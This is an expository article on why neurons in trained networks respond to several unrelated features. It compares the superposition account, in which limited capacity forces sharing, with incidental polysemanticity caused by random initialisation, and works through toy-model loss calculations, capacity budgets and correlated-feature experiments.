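# Why neurons in trained networks respond to several unrelated features: compression under limited capacity or a byproduct of training

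## Neurons that respond to unrelated things, and two kinds of cause

An artificial neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and, in most of the layers discussed here, passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation. A common choice of nonlinear function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights start out random. Training then changes them in small steps, by gradient descent, to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are.

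Researchers learn what a neuron responds to by looking for the inputs that activate it, since nobody chooses its role in advance. Some neurons, called monosemantic, respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a certain angle. Others, called polysemantic, respond to several apparently unrelated things.

Two explanations of polysemantic neurons have a worked-out theory behind them. The first is that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, and sharing neurons lowers the loss. The second is that the random starting weights can by chance assign two features to the same neuron, and training leaves them there, even when the network has neurons to spare. Both may be true, for different neurons or to different degrees.

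### A neuron for cats and cars

The best-known polysemantic neuron is unit 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a way to find out what such a neuron responds to without relying on photographs alone. The method starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to raise the neuron's activation. What appears in the finished image is there because it raised the activation, whereas a photograph that activates the neuron also contains much that did not contribute. A single run tends to show only part of what a neuron responds to, so the method can also generate several images at once, with an extra term in the objective that rewards differences between them. For many neurons, the varied images still show related things. One unit in a late layer, for example, yields balls of different kinds. Unit 55 yields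 cats, foxes and cars.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) re-examined this neuron and concluded that it does not respond to something cats and cars share, such as roundness or gloss. The generated images contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars, with no common element that would account for all of them. The researchers also point out that such neurons make it harder to work out what a network computes. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections that can't be considered separately.

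Language models have such neurons too. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows one in GPT2-Medium that responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions. It is harder to say how common they are. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the terminology, cites an attempt to have GPT-4 explain the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. A short explanation captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them, or under 2%, but short explanations can fail for reasons other than a neuron having several meanings.

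Lists of top-activating inputs can also make a neuron look more meaningful than it is. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 2021 work by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found coherent patterns for random directions about as often as for trained neurons. The evidence for the cat-and-car neuron is stronger than most because it includes images built from scratch.

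### Features and their directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a dog". The term is hard to define more precisely, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They settle on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admit that this is slightly circular. Of the other two definitions, one counts any function of the input, which would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The other counts only properties that people understand, but a network may well use some that nobody has recognised yet.

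Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on the choice of features. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes a four-neuron network that learns to multiply two numbers, x and y. The network can use the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, in which case its neurons respond to the sum or the difference. Those neurons look polysemantic if the features are taken to be x and y, but not if they are taken to be x + y and x − y. It is hard to see a similar redescription for a neuron that responds to both whiskers and car fronts.

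A layer of m neurons produces m activations for each input, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point in m-dimensional space. In the simplest picture, which Elhage and colleagues adopt, each feature adds a fixed vector to that point, scaled by how strongly the feature is present. With n features of strengths f₁ to fₙ, the activations are

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ.

The vector wᵢ is the feature direction of feature i. A neuron is monosemantic when only one feature direction has a sizeable component along its axis, and polysemantic when the directions of several unrelated features do.

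### Where the question makes sense

In some layers, there is no reason to expect a feature direction to line up with a neuron's axis. The standard example is word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input of a language model. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M and put M⁻¹ in front of the weights that read the embeddings, the two changes cancel. The network computes exactly what it did before, but each coordinate now holds a different mixture of the old ones. The choice of axes, and so the meaning of any single coordinate, is arbitrary. The same is true of the residual stream, the main channel between the layers of a transformer, which is the usual architecture of language models.

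The axes do matter in a layer that applies a ReLU to each neuron separately. The ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, and they typically reserve the word "neuron" for the axes of such a basis. The units of convolutional image networks are neurons in this sense, as are those in the multilayer perceptron blocks of transformers.

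Like a nonlinearity, an L1 penalty on activations can single out the axes. The penalty is a term in the training loss proportional to the sum of the activations' absolute values, and turning the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees raises that sum from 1 to 1.41. Lecomte and colleagues, who proposed that neurons can come to represent several features by accident, use this penalty in the model in their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*. When a reader asked why they needed it, the answer was that the whole space would otherwise be rotationally symmetric, and asking whether a particular neuron represents more than one feature would no longer mean much.

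A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will. The evidence from image networks is consistent with such a partial tendency. Szegedy and colleagues had found random directions just as meaningful as neurons' axes, while Bau, Zhou and colleagues had found the axes interpretable more often. *Feature Visualization* mostly supports the second finding, reporting that random directions often seem interpretable, but at a lower rate. A polysemantic neuron in a layer with a privileged basis therefore needs an explanation, unlike a polysemantic coordinate of a word embedding.

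### Polysemantic neurons without any compression

It is tempting to read a polysemantic neuron as a sign of crowding. An example from Shi and colleagues, with two features and two neurons, shows that this does not follow. Give each feature its own neuron, so that w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), and the activations are simply (f₁, f₂). Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees. They become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the activations become

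- first neuron: 0.71 (f₁ − f₂)
- second neuron: 0.71 (f₁ + f₂)

Both neurons now respond to both features. But the two directions are still at right angles, since their inner product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, and projecting the activations onto each direction returns f₁ and f₂ exactly. The layer still stores two numbers in two neurons.

Polysemanticity describes how neurons respond, so it depends on the choice of axes, whereas superposition concerns how feature directions relate to each other, which rotation doesn't change. In the standard sense from Elhage and colleagues, a layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so a third feature has to overlap with at least one of the others, and reading along its direction also picks up part of the overlapping feature. This error is called interference. In a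 layer with a privileged basis, superposition produces polysemantic neurons because there are more features than neurons. The rotated pair shows that polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition.

Some authors define superposition without comparing the number of features with the number of dimensions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), whose definition Shi and colleagues adopt, requires that each feature's direction overlap with another's and that a single decoder can read every feature back to within a stated tolerance. (Overlap need not be harmful under this definition, since interference between correlated features can reinforce the signal.) The two definitions disagree about the case that the explanation by accident describes. Suppose two features share one neuron, one as a positive activation and the other as a negative one, while a second neuron is unused.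 Their directions lie on the same line, and a ReLU can still read both back as long as they rarely occur together. This counts as superposition under the definition based on overlap and recovery, but not under the one based on counting, because there are enough dimensions for both features.

| Arrangement on two neurons | A polysemantic neuron? | Overlapping directions? | More features than dimensions? |
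|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, one neuron each | No | No | No |
| The same, rotated by 45 degrees | Yes | No | No |
| Two features on one neuron with opposite signs, the other neuron idle | Yes | Yes | No |
| Three features | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rotated code has no disadvantage if everything that follows is linear, but applying a ReLU to each neuron loses information. Both features at strength 1 give (0, 1.41). The second feature alone at strength 2 gives (−1.41, 1.41), which the ReLU turns into the same (0, 1.41). This loss creates an incentive to line features up with neurons. The ReLU output still distinguishes the features when they appear one at a time, so the confusion arises only from inputs that contain both. If features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, such inputs are rare and the incentive is weak. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* makes the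 general point that regularization or the noise in gradient descent may outweigh such a small effect, and training may end in a low-loss solution that mixes unrelated features even though a cleaner and better one exists. It considers this one of the most likely alternatives to superposition for explaining real polysemantic neurons, but still expects superposition to cause a substantial fraction of them.

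### Adaptation and byproduct

Biologists have long argued over a similar question, whether a given trait is an adaptation or a byproduct. An adaptation arose because it helped its bearers survive and reproduce. A byproduct arose as a side effect of something else, though it may later become useful. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) takes its central example from architecture. The dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on rounded arches, and where two arches meet at right angles they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Each of the four spandrels holds a mosaic, with an evangelist in the wide upper part and a man pouring water in the narrow part below. The spandrels exist because setting a dome on rounded arches produces them, but the mosaicists fitted their design to the spaces so well that a visitor could think the spaces were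 made for it.

Gould and Lewontin objected to assuming that a trait's present use is the reason it arose. *Tyrannosaurus* presumably used its tiny front legs for something, but they are the shrunken version of an ancestor's longer limbs and may have shrunk as a side effect of growth in the head and hind legs. They also objected to accepting an explanation merely because it fit the data. A biologist had placed a stuffed male near the nests of mountain bluebirds, once before the eggs were laid and twice after, and found that the resident male's aggression faded. He concluded that males guard against rivals when paternity is at stake. Gould and Lewontin replied that the bird might have just learned that the stuffed male was a dummy. They suggested the obvious test of showing the dummy to a male for the first time after the eggs were laid.

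For neural networks, their list of alternatives to adaptation is more useful than the spandrel itself. Every such dome must have spandrels, but sharing that results from the random starting weights is avoidable, since another random start would pair different features, or none. A closer analogy is genetic drift, random change in a finite population that can fix a variant no better than its rival, or even worse. What they call multiple adaptive peaks may be closer still. On windy coasts, the West Indian land snail *Cerion* develops thick, white, squat shells. There are at least two routes to whiteness, two to thickness and three to squatness, and all 12 combinations occur in the Bahamas. All of the shells are adaptive, but only history explains why one island has one combination and its neighbour another.

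If training is compared to evolution, the loss plays the role of selection, the architecture supplies the constraints, and chance enters through the starting weights and the noise in training. The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* draws this comparison while granting that gradient descent is not literally evolution. It argues that without knowing how a system developed, one can hardly tell a pleasing story about it from a useful analysis. An interview with the researcher Naomi Saphra in Quanta Magazine (2025) adds that structures in a language model that seem important may be vestigial, left over from earlier in training and no longer used, which someone looking only at the finished model could easily miss.

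### What "adaptive" can mean

A training objective can include terms besides task error, such as an L1 penalty, so anyone who calls shared neurons adaptive has to say which quantity the sharing is supposed to lower. Even then, "adaptive" covers three separate claims. To distinguish them, let S be the lowest loss a given architecture can reach with shared neurons, and U the lowest it can reach without them.

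Sharing is optimal for the loss if S is less than U. Whether this condition holds depends on the loss, the data and the architecture, not on how any particular network is trained. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), Scherlis and colleagues treat the dimensions of a layer as a limited capacity and ask how the best solution would divide it among the features. They find that features share dimensions only where a little more capacity would lower the loss by the same amount for each of them.

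The claim that low loss requires sharing means that networks with sharing can get below some loss threshold and networks without it cannot. If S is less than U, such a threshold always exists, but the gap between S and U may be too small to matter. If an unshared network's loss is only a thousandth higher than S, sharing is still optimal, but for most purposes it isn't necessary.

The historical claim that sharing arose because it lowered the loss is informative only if it means that sharing a neuron lowered the loss more than keeping the features apart would have. Otherwise it is true, in a loose sense, of everything in a trained network, since gradient descent moves the weights so as to lower the loss. *Incidental polysemanticity* gives an example that fits only the loose reading. At the start of training, one neuron happens to be slightly correlated with both dogs and airplanes. Training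 strengthens its response to each, which reduces the error on each. Every step lowers the loss, but having both features on the same neuron has helped with neither. If neurons happened to be scarce, this arrangement might even be optimal, but it would still have arisen by accident.

### The two accounts

On the capacity account, features share neurons because there are more features than dimensions and sharing lowers the loss. Olah and colleagues suggested this in 2020, and Elhage and colleagues developed the standard version. A space of m dimensions holds only m exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with m. A layer can therefore represent far more than m features, with some interference between them. When features are sparse, overlapping ones seldom occur in the same input, and a nonlinearity can remove much of the small remaining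 error. Interference can then raise the loss by less than representing the extra features lowers it. Small networks trained on artificial data behave this way, though Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. On this account, sharing is optimal in the sense above and arose for that reason, and it is also necessary where good performance depends on representing more features than there are neurons.

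On the incidental account, a neuron can come to respond to unrelated features even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, argue that random starting weights will sometimes make one neuron the best early match for two unrelated features, and that training then strengthens the overlap. This requires something to push each feature towards a single neuron, which they argue regularization and noise in the neurons' activity can both do. Their small demonstration network has enough neurons for every feature, and a solution with separate neurons reproduces the inputs as well as the solutions with shared ones, so sharing has no advantage there. It may even be a handicap, because *Incidental polysemanticity* allows that in some circumstances the network could get stuck in a local optimum, a solution that no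 small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere.

Lecomte and colleagues describe their explanation as "non-mutually exclusive" with the capacity account, and both can apply to the same neuron. A shortage of dimensions means that some features must share, while the starting weights may determine which ones. Other causes are also possible, as the rotated pair shows. Shi and colleagues note that Bereska and Gavves, in an earlier review, weigh rotation, redundancy due to training noise and superposition as competing explanations and adopt superposition as a working hypothesis. Nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model. The causes may leave similar traces, and *Incidental polysemanticity* does not settle whether the final weights are enough to distinguish accidental sharing from necessary sharing, or whether one also needs a record of training.

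## How a shortage of dimensions makes sharing pay

According to the capacity account, letting features share dimensions lowers the loss when features outnumber dimensions. This is hard to check in an image classifier because nobody has a complete list of its features, so Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen. In the smallest of these networks, one can compare the loss of different arrangements of features by hand.

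### A network that compresses and rebuilds its input

The input is a list x of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. A feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, and its strength is then a random number between 0 and 1. Otherwise its strength is 0. At 90% sparsity, for example, p is 0.1. The network turns the list into m numbers and then tries to recover the original:

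- compressed list: h = Wx
- output: ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the feature direction wᵢ. Multiplying h by Wᵀ reads each feature by projecting h onto that feature's direction. The bias b contains one adjustable number per feature. The loss is the squared error between input and output, averaged over inputs, with each feature's error multiplied by an importance Iᵢ:

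L = average of Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − outputᵢ)²

The importances reflect that some features help more than others. For example, a detector for floppy ears helps a dog-breed classifier more than most other detectors do.

The compressed layer has no nonlinearity of its own, so it has no privileged basis. Strictly speaking, the model therefore explains why feature directions overlap, but not why a particular neuron responds to two unrelated features.

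Before the ReLU, the output for feature i is

‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ.

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. Without the ReLU, interference always does too much damage for sharing to pay. Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result on linear networks to show that the loss then behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (wⱼ·wᵢ)².

The first sum falls as the network stores more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. For two features of importance 1 in a single dimension, the expression simplifies to 1 + (1 − a − c)², where a and c are the squares of their weights. This can't go below 1, and the network already reaches 1 by storing one feature and dropping the other.

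The ReLU changes this because it turns negative numbers into zero. When only feature i is present and wⱼ points away from wᵢ, the interference on feature j is negative, so the ReLU correctly sets the output for feature j to zero. A slightly negative bⱼ can also remove small positive interference, although it weakens feature j's own signal. When features are sparse, most inputs that contain any feature contain only one, so the network can remove most of the interference.

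### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two equally important features share one dimension. Each feature has a strength of 0 or 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. The network stores the features as an antipodal pair, with weights 1 and −1, so h = x₁ − x₂. It reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

| Features present | Probability | h | Output | Squared error |
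|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| First only | p(1 − p) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second only | p(1 − p) | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Both | p² | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

The network makes errors only when both features are present, because they cancel and the input looks empty. The expected loss is therefore 2p². If the network instead stores the first feature and ignores the second, it makes an error of 1 whenever the second is present, so the expected loss is p. Sharing is better when 2p² < p, which means p is below 1/2. At p = 0.1, the expected loss is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 with one feature dropped. At p = 0.01, the loss from sharing is one-fiftieth of the loss from dropping a feature.

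This benefit depends on the nonlinear readout. The best linear readout of h explains only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are.

The threshold of 1/2 is specific to this example. A network that ignores a feature can still use its bias to output the feature's average, which reduces the loss from dropping the feature to p(1 − p). The antipodal pair has a lower loss than this alternative only when p is below 1/3. If strengths vary uniformly between 0 and 1, two features that occur together cancel only partly, and the corresponding threshold is 4/7. In each version, when p is small, the loss from dropping a feature is roughly proportional to p, while the loss from sharing is proportional to p², so sharing must eventually become the better option as features get rarer.

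Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) point out in *Emergent Phases of Superposition* that the argument also works for larger networks. If m features each have their own dimension, adding one more feature directly opposite an existing one brings a gain of order p and adds interference of order p². So as long as features are independent and rare, a network with more features than dimensions can always improve on an arrangement without overlap.

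### Pairs, pentagons and the phase diagram

A larger set of features can share dimensions in more ways. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the inputs were dense, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two antipodal pairs and dropped the least important. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five as a pentagon.

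In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have an inner product of 0.31. Non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart and have an inner product of −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative interference but not the positive. Training counters the positive interference by making the biases slightly negative, and lengthens the vectors to compensate. The pentagon leaves more interference after the ReLU than two antipodal pairs do, but it has room for the fifth feature.

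A larger network with 20 features and five dimensions showed the same progression. As sparsity rose, the less important features began to share dimensions while the most important ones still had their own. The results changed little with 80 features and 20 dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues went back to two features in one dimension to find out where one arrangement gives way to another. They drew a phase diagram, like the charts that show when water is ice, liquid or steam. One axis is the importance of the second feature, from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and the other is how often features occur. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The second feature was either dropped, stored on its own, or stored in the same dimension as the first.

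The calculation with strengths of 0 or 1 gives a simplified version of this diagram. Suppose the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I. Dropping the second feature gives a loss of Ip, dropping the first gives p, and the antipodal pair gives (1 + I)p². The pair has the lowest loss when p is below I/(1 + I) if the second feature is less important, or below 1/(1 + I) if it is more important. So two equally important features share a dimension when p is below 1/2, but features whose importance differs by a factor of ten share one only when p is below 1/11. The changes are abrupt because the best arrangement switches where two loss curves cross, with no intermediate arrangement.

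These diagrams don't prove which arrangement is best. As Shi and colleagues note, the experimental version shows where training ended up, and the theoretical version compares only a few candidates chosen in advance. In a comment published with the Elhage paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact loss for two features in one dimension without a bias, and found a candidate that Elhage and colleagues had missed. When features are common and both are important, the best solution can give them nearly the same weight, about 0.71. He called this the "confused feature" regime.

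The example with strengths of 0 or 1 shows why such a code can have a lower loss than the alternatives. If both features are present, the output is correctly (1, 1). If only one is present, the output is (0.5, 0.5), which shows that a feature is present but not which one. The expected loss is p(1 − p). That is less than p, the expected loss from dropping a feature when there is no bias, and less than 2p² when p is above 1/3. The two features then share a dimension because they are common. This sharing still results from a shortage of dimensions, but it isn't superposition in the sense that requires each feature to be readable, because the network can't distinguish the two.

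McGrath also found settings in which the loss has two separate minima, and noted that the better one can be harder to reach from a random start. Elhage and colleagues had a similar problem with two dimensions, where gradient descent had trouble moving from one geometry to another. For their cleanest results, they therefore trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. The main findings are still easy to reproduce. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each did so independently, although the Redwood group found that the phase diagram looked quite different with other activation functions.

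### Capacity as a budget

Antipodal pairs and pentagons are particular shapes. Scherlis and colleagues, in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, give a more general description by asking what fraction of a dimension each feature receives. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes feature i itself. If no other direction overlaps with wᵢ, the numerator and denominator are equal and Cᵢ is 1. In an antipodal pair of unit vectors, the denominator is 1 + 1, so each feature has half a dimension. In a regular pentagon the denominator is 2.5 and each feature has two fifths. A dropped feature has none. (Elhage and colleagues used the same quantity under the name of feature dimensionality.)

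The capacities can never add up to more than the number of dimensions:

ΣCᵢ ≤ m.

The five features in the pentagon each have a capacity of two fifths, so together they use both available dimensions. Capacity depends only on the features' directions, so it doesn't measure how accurately a network can read a feature.

If more capacity for a feature always lowers the loss, the best solution uses all the available capacity. Features with a fraction of a dimension must then have the same marginal benefit from extra capacity, since otherwise moving capacity from one to another would lower the loss. A feature with a whole dimension may have a higher marginal benefit, but it can't use more than one dimension. A dropped feature's marginal benefit is too low to justify giving it any capacity.

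Sharing also requires diminishing returns. If each further bit of capacity helps a feature more than the last one did, it is better to concentrate capacity on a few features and drop the rest. To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues study a network that computes something, instead of storing and rebuilding its input. The target is a weighted sum of squares, Σvᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ plays the role of importance, and the network has m neurons that each square their input. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. After the best choice of bias, the expected loss is

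(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)².

Here k is the kurtosis of a feature, which measures how much of its variation comes from rare, large values. For a variable with mean zero, kurtosis is the average of x⁴ divided by the square of the average of x². A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Sparse features have a higher kurtosis because they are usually zero and occasionally far from it. If a feature is present with probability p, and its values when present are uniformly distributed over an interval centered on zero, its kurtosis is 1.8/p, which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6.

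The first sum in the loss penalises the network for getting the real features wrong, and the second penalises it for responding to products of features that are irrelevant to the target. At k = 3, both sums have a factor of 2. With all importances equal to 1, the loss is twice that of the linear network above, where sharing never helped. Above 3, the first sum has more weight, and some overlap between features becomes worthwhile. In this model, returns diminish only when the kurtosis is above 3. At or below 3, the network can do no better than to give the m most important features a dimension each and drop the others.

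For a kurtosis above 3, the best allocation is

Cᵢ = [(k − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2] / (k − 3),

with any result below 0 replaced by 0 and any result above 1 replaced by 1. The number λ acts as a price for capacity, set so that the capacities add up to m.

Take six features, three dimensions and a kurtosis of 9, which corresponds to p = 0.2. If all importances are 1, the price comes out at 1.6 and each feature receives (8/1.6 − 2)/6 = 0.5, or half a dimension. Now raise the importance of one feature to V while the others stay at 1. That feature receives a whole dimension once

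V ≥ (k − 1)(n − 1) / [(k − 3)(m − 1) + 2(n − 1)] = 40/22 ≈ 1.8.

At that point, the other five divide the remaining two dimensions, with two fifths each. If we lower V instead, the network drops the feature at about 0.36. The range of importance in which a feature shares widens as features become sparser:

| Kurtosis | Probability of being present | Dropped at or below | Whole dimension at or above |
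|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 1.82 |
| 90 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.42 |

The exact numbers are specific to the quadratic model. Scherlis and colleagues ran both types of network with quadratic, ReLU and GeLU (a smooth relative of ReLU) functions and found broadly the same outcomes, with some clear differences. In the quadratic model, a feature at least 2.5 times as important as the other five gets its own dimension however sparse the features are. In the compressing network of Elhage and colleagues, which also has six features in three dimensions, a feature can still share a dimension when it is orders of magnitude more important than the others. That network also has a large region where features get almost exactly half a dimension each, presumably because they form antipodal pairs.

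How features share dimensions affects how hard a network is to interpret. With a suitable choice of axes, an antipodal pair of features occupies one neuron, which then has two meanings. In the quadratic model, all the partly represented features form a single large group, and each spreads over many neurons whichever axes one chooses. A shortage of dimensions therefore does not determine how many meanings a typical neuron has.

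### Features that occur together

Features in real data are correlated, unlike the independent features considered so far. These correlations affect which features share dimensions and how much error the sharing causes.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on features that always appeared together or never did. With two dimensions and two pairs of features that always appeared together, training placed the members of each pair at right angles, so they didn't interfere. Features that never appeared together ended up in opposite directions, an arrangement that fails only when both are present. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, there was no room for right angles, and the members of each pair lay side by side. In a similar experiment with less sparse features, such adjacent features merged into one direction, which preserved their sum but lost their difference.

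The capacity account therefore predicts that features are more likely to share a dimension if they rarely occur together. A cat and a car, for example, are good candidates if photographs seldom show both. Elhage and colleagues conclude that if the groupings were random, one could detect polysemantic neurons by comparing several networks, but with correlated data, different networks may well combine the same features.

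Interference can also be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* trained a network of the same form on passages from Wikipedia. The features were 10,000 common words, each given a strength of 1 if it occurred in the passage. If the directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlap, the presence of "December" raises the output for "Christmas". This is often a correct guess because the words tend to occur together, though it would be an error if they were independent. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the network reconstructed that word better from the whole passage than from "Beatles" alone. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed most of the false positives.

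This kind of sharing produces recognisable shapes. In a network with 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning. With 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same passages. No two months had directions at right angles, yet a linear decoder recovered 98% of their variance.

The clusters faded at 800 dimensions but came back when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Storing n features separately enough for the ReLU to filter out the interference requires a total squared weight of about n, while keeping only the m main patterns of co-occurrence requires about m. Weight decay therefore favours overlap between correlated features, in addition to any pressure from the narrow layer.

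A neuron that responds to both "December" and "Christmas" is not very puzzling, since the two are related. Including correlations between features makes the capacity account more realistic, but the neuron that responds to cats and cars still looks more like the antipodal pairs, which work well for features that rarely occur together.

### Thousands of features

Guo and colleagues used the same ReLU network with 10,000 equally important features instead of five, and varied the number of dimensions. An average input contained 50 of the features. Narrow networks stored some features as vectors of normal length and gave the rest vectors of almost zero length, even though all the features were statistically identical. As the layer widened, the network stored more features, and at a critical width it stored all of them.

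Their explanation is a large-scale version of the choice between p and 2p². A dropped feature costs the same whatever the width. A stored feature suffers interference from the other features present, and this weakens as the layer widens, because random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of about 1/m. If E is the average number of features present, the two costs balance at a width of roughly

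E log(n/E),

up to a constant factor. For E = 50 and n = 10,000 this expression is about 265. The critical width therefore depends mostly on how many features are present at once and only weakly on how many exist. The loss also changes its behaviour there: it depends little on width below the critical point and falls roughly as 1/m above it, a pattern that matters for the scaling of language models.

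At every width shown, the network stored more features than it had dimensions. The ratio of features to dimensions rose with width at first and peaked near the critical width. Adding dimensions to a narrow network can therefore increase crowding, because the network uses the new room to store features it had dropped. Beyond the critical width, there are no more features to add, so further widening reduces the overlap.

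When some features were more common than others, the network tended to store the common ones first and give them more capacity. It then needed a wider layer to represent every feature, because it stored the rare ones last, but its loss at a given width was lower.

Storing this many features does not guarantee that anything can read them. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) prove that a readout of the same ReLU form can identify which features are present when each is either fully on or fully off. If the directions are sufficiently well spread and the features occur at random, it succeeds with high probability for up to about m/log n features at a time. To guarantee success for every combination of a given size, they have to limit that size to about √m, even for some of the most evenly spread directions. The theorems show which directions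 would work, but they do not show that minimising the squared error leads to them.

### A dimension for every feature

If features share because dimensions are scarce, they should stop when each can have its own. This is the central prediction of the capacity account, and it follows directly from the budget. At m = n the capacities must add up to n, and none can exceed 1, so every one of them is 1. That is possible only if all the feature directions are at right angles. The threshold for a whole dimension gives the same answer for equally important features. With m = n, the expression becomes

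(k − 1)(n − 1) / [(k − 3)(n − 1) + 2(n − 1)] = 1,

whatever the kurtosis. A feature no longer has to be more important than the others to deserve a whole dimension.

The compressing network with a ReLU behaves the same way at its minimum. With W set to the identity matrix and b to zero, it reproduces every input exactly. Overlapping directions can't do this, because when all features are present every output has to be positive, so the ReLU has no effect and exact reconstruction requires WᵀW to be the identity. Overlap should therefore disappear, but each coordinate of h may still mix several features, because the directions can be rotated relative to the axes.

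Two experiments with artificial data confirm this. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes networks trained on 12 features with circular correlations, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with 12, it placed them at right angles to one another.

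In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained a network to take in evidence for n classes, pass it through a layer of m dimensions and name the class with the most evidence. When m equalled n, the network learned orthogonal directions for the classes. The researchers made 1,000 attempts to find adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. They found none, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one. Networks with fewer dimensions than classes were vulnerable, and more so when there were more classes. This result extends the prediction from rebuilding an input to classifying it.

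With real images, giving a network as many dimensions as classes greatly reduced sharing but did not end it. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a layer of adjustable width just before the output of vision transformers and measured the overlap between class directions as the average absolute value of the cosine. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, widening the layer from two dimensions to ten reduced the overlap from 0.61 to 0.12. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, widening it from 20 dimensions to 100 reduced the overlap from 0.16 to 0.06.

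Some of the remainder may come from the task. A classifier of this kind uses only the differences between class scores, so subtracting the same vector from every class direction doesn't change its predictions. Subtracting the average from ten orthogonal directions of equal length gives each pair a cosine of −1/9, or about −0.11, which is close to the overlap measured on CIFAR-10. With 100 classes the same effect gives only 0.01, which leaves most of the 0.06 unexplained. The pattern of overlaps was also similar between networks trained from different random starts, with a correlation of 0.92 on CIFAR-100 at full width. We would not expect such regularity if the overlap came from random differences in the starting weights. Stevinson and colleagues attribute the shared pattern to classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs.

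A layer can also be short of usable dimensions when it has far more neurons than the task has classes. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with 384 dimensions and no narrow layer on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, using different amounts of weight decay. From the weakest setting to the strongest, the number of directions that accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations fell from 29 to six. At the strongest setting, the attacks followed the overlaps between class directions much more closely, as they had in networks with a narrow layer.

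Finally, the prediction describes the lowest possible loss, and training may stop before reaching it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the toy experiment with 20 equally important features in 20 dimensions. In the first run, about 8% of the features seemed to be in superposition at 95% sparsity, and about 82% at 99%, because the network had not trained for long enough. Rare features appear in few training batches, so the weights that store them rarely get a useful update and need more training steps than those for common features. Separating the features also reduces the loss only slightly. In the example with strengths of 0 or 1, if a network has room for both features but still stores them as an antipodal pair, this adds only 2p² to the loss, or 0.0002 at 99% sparsity.

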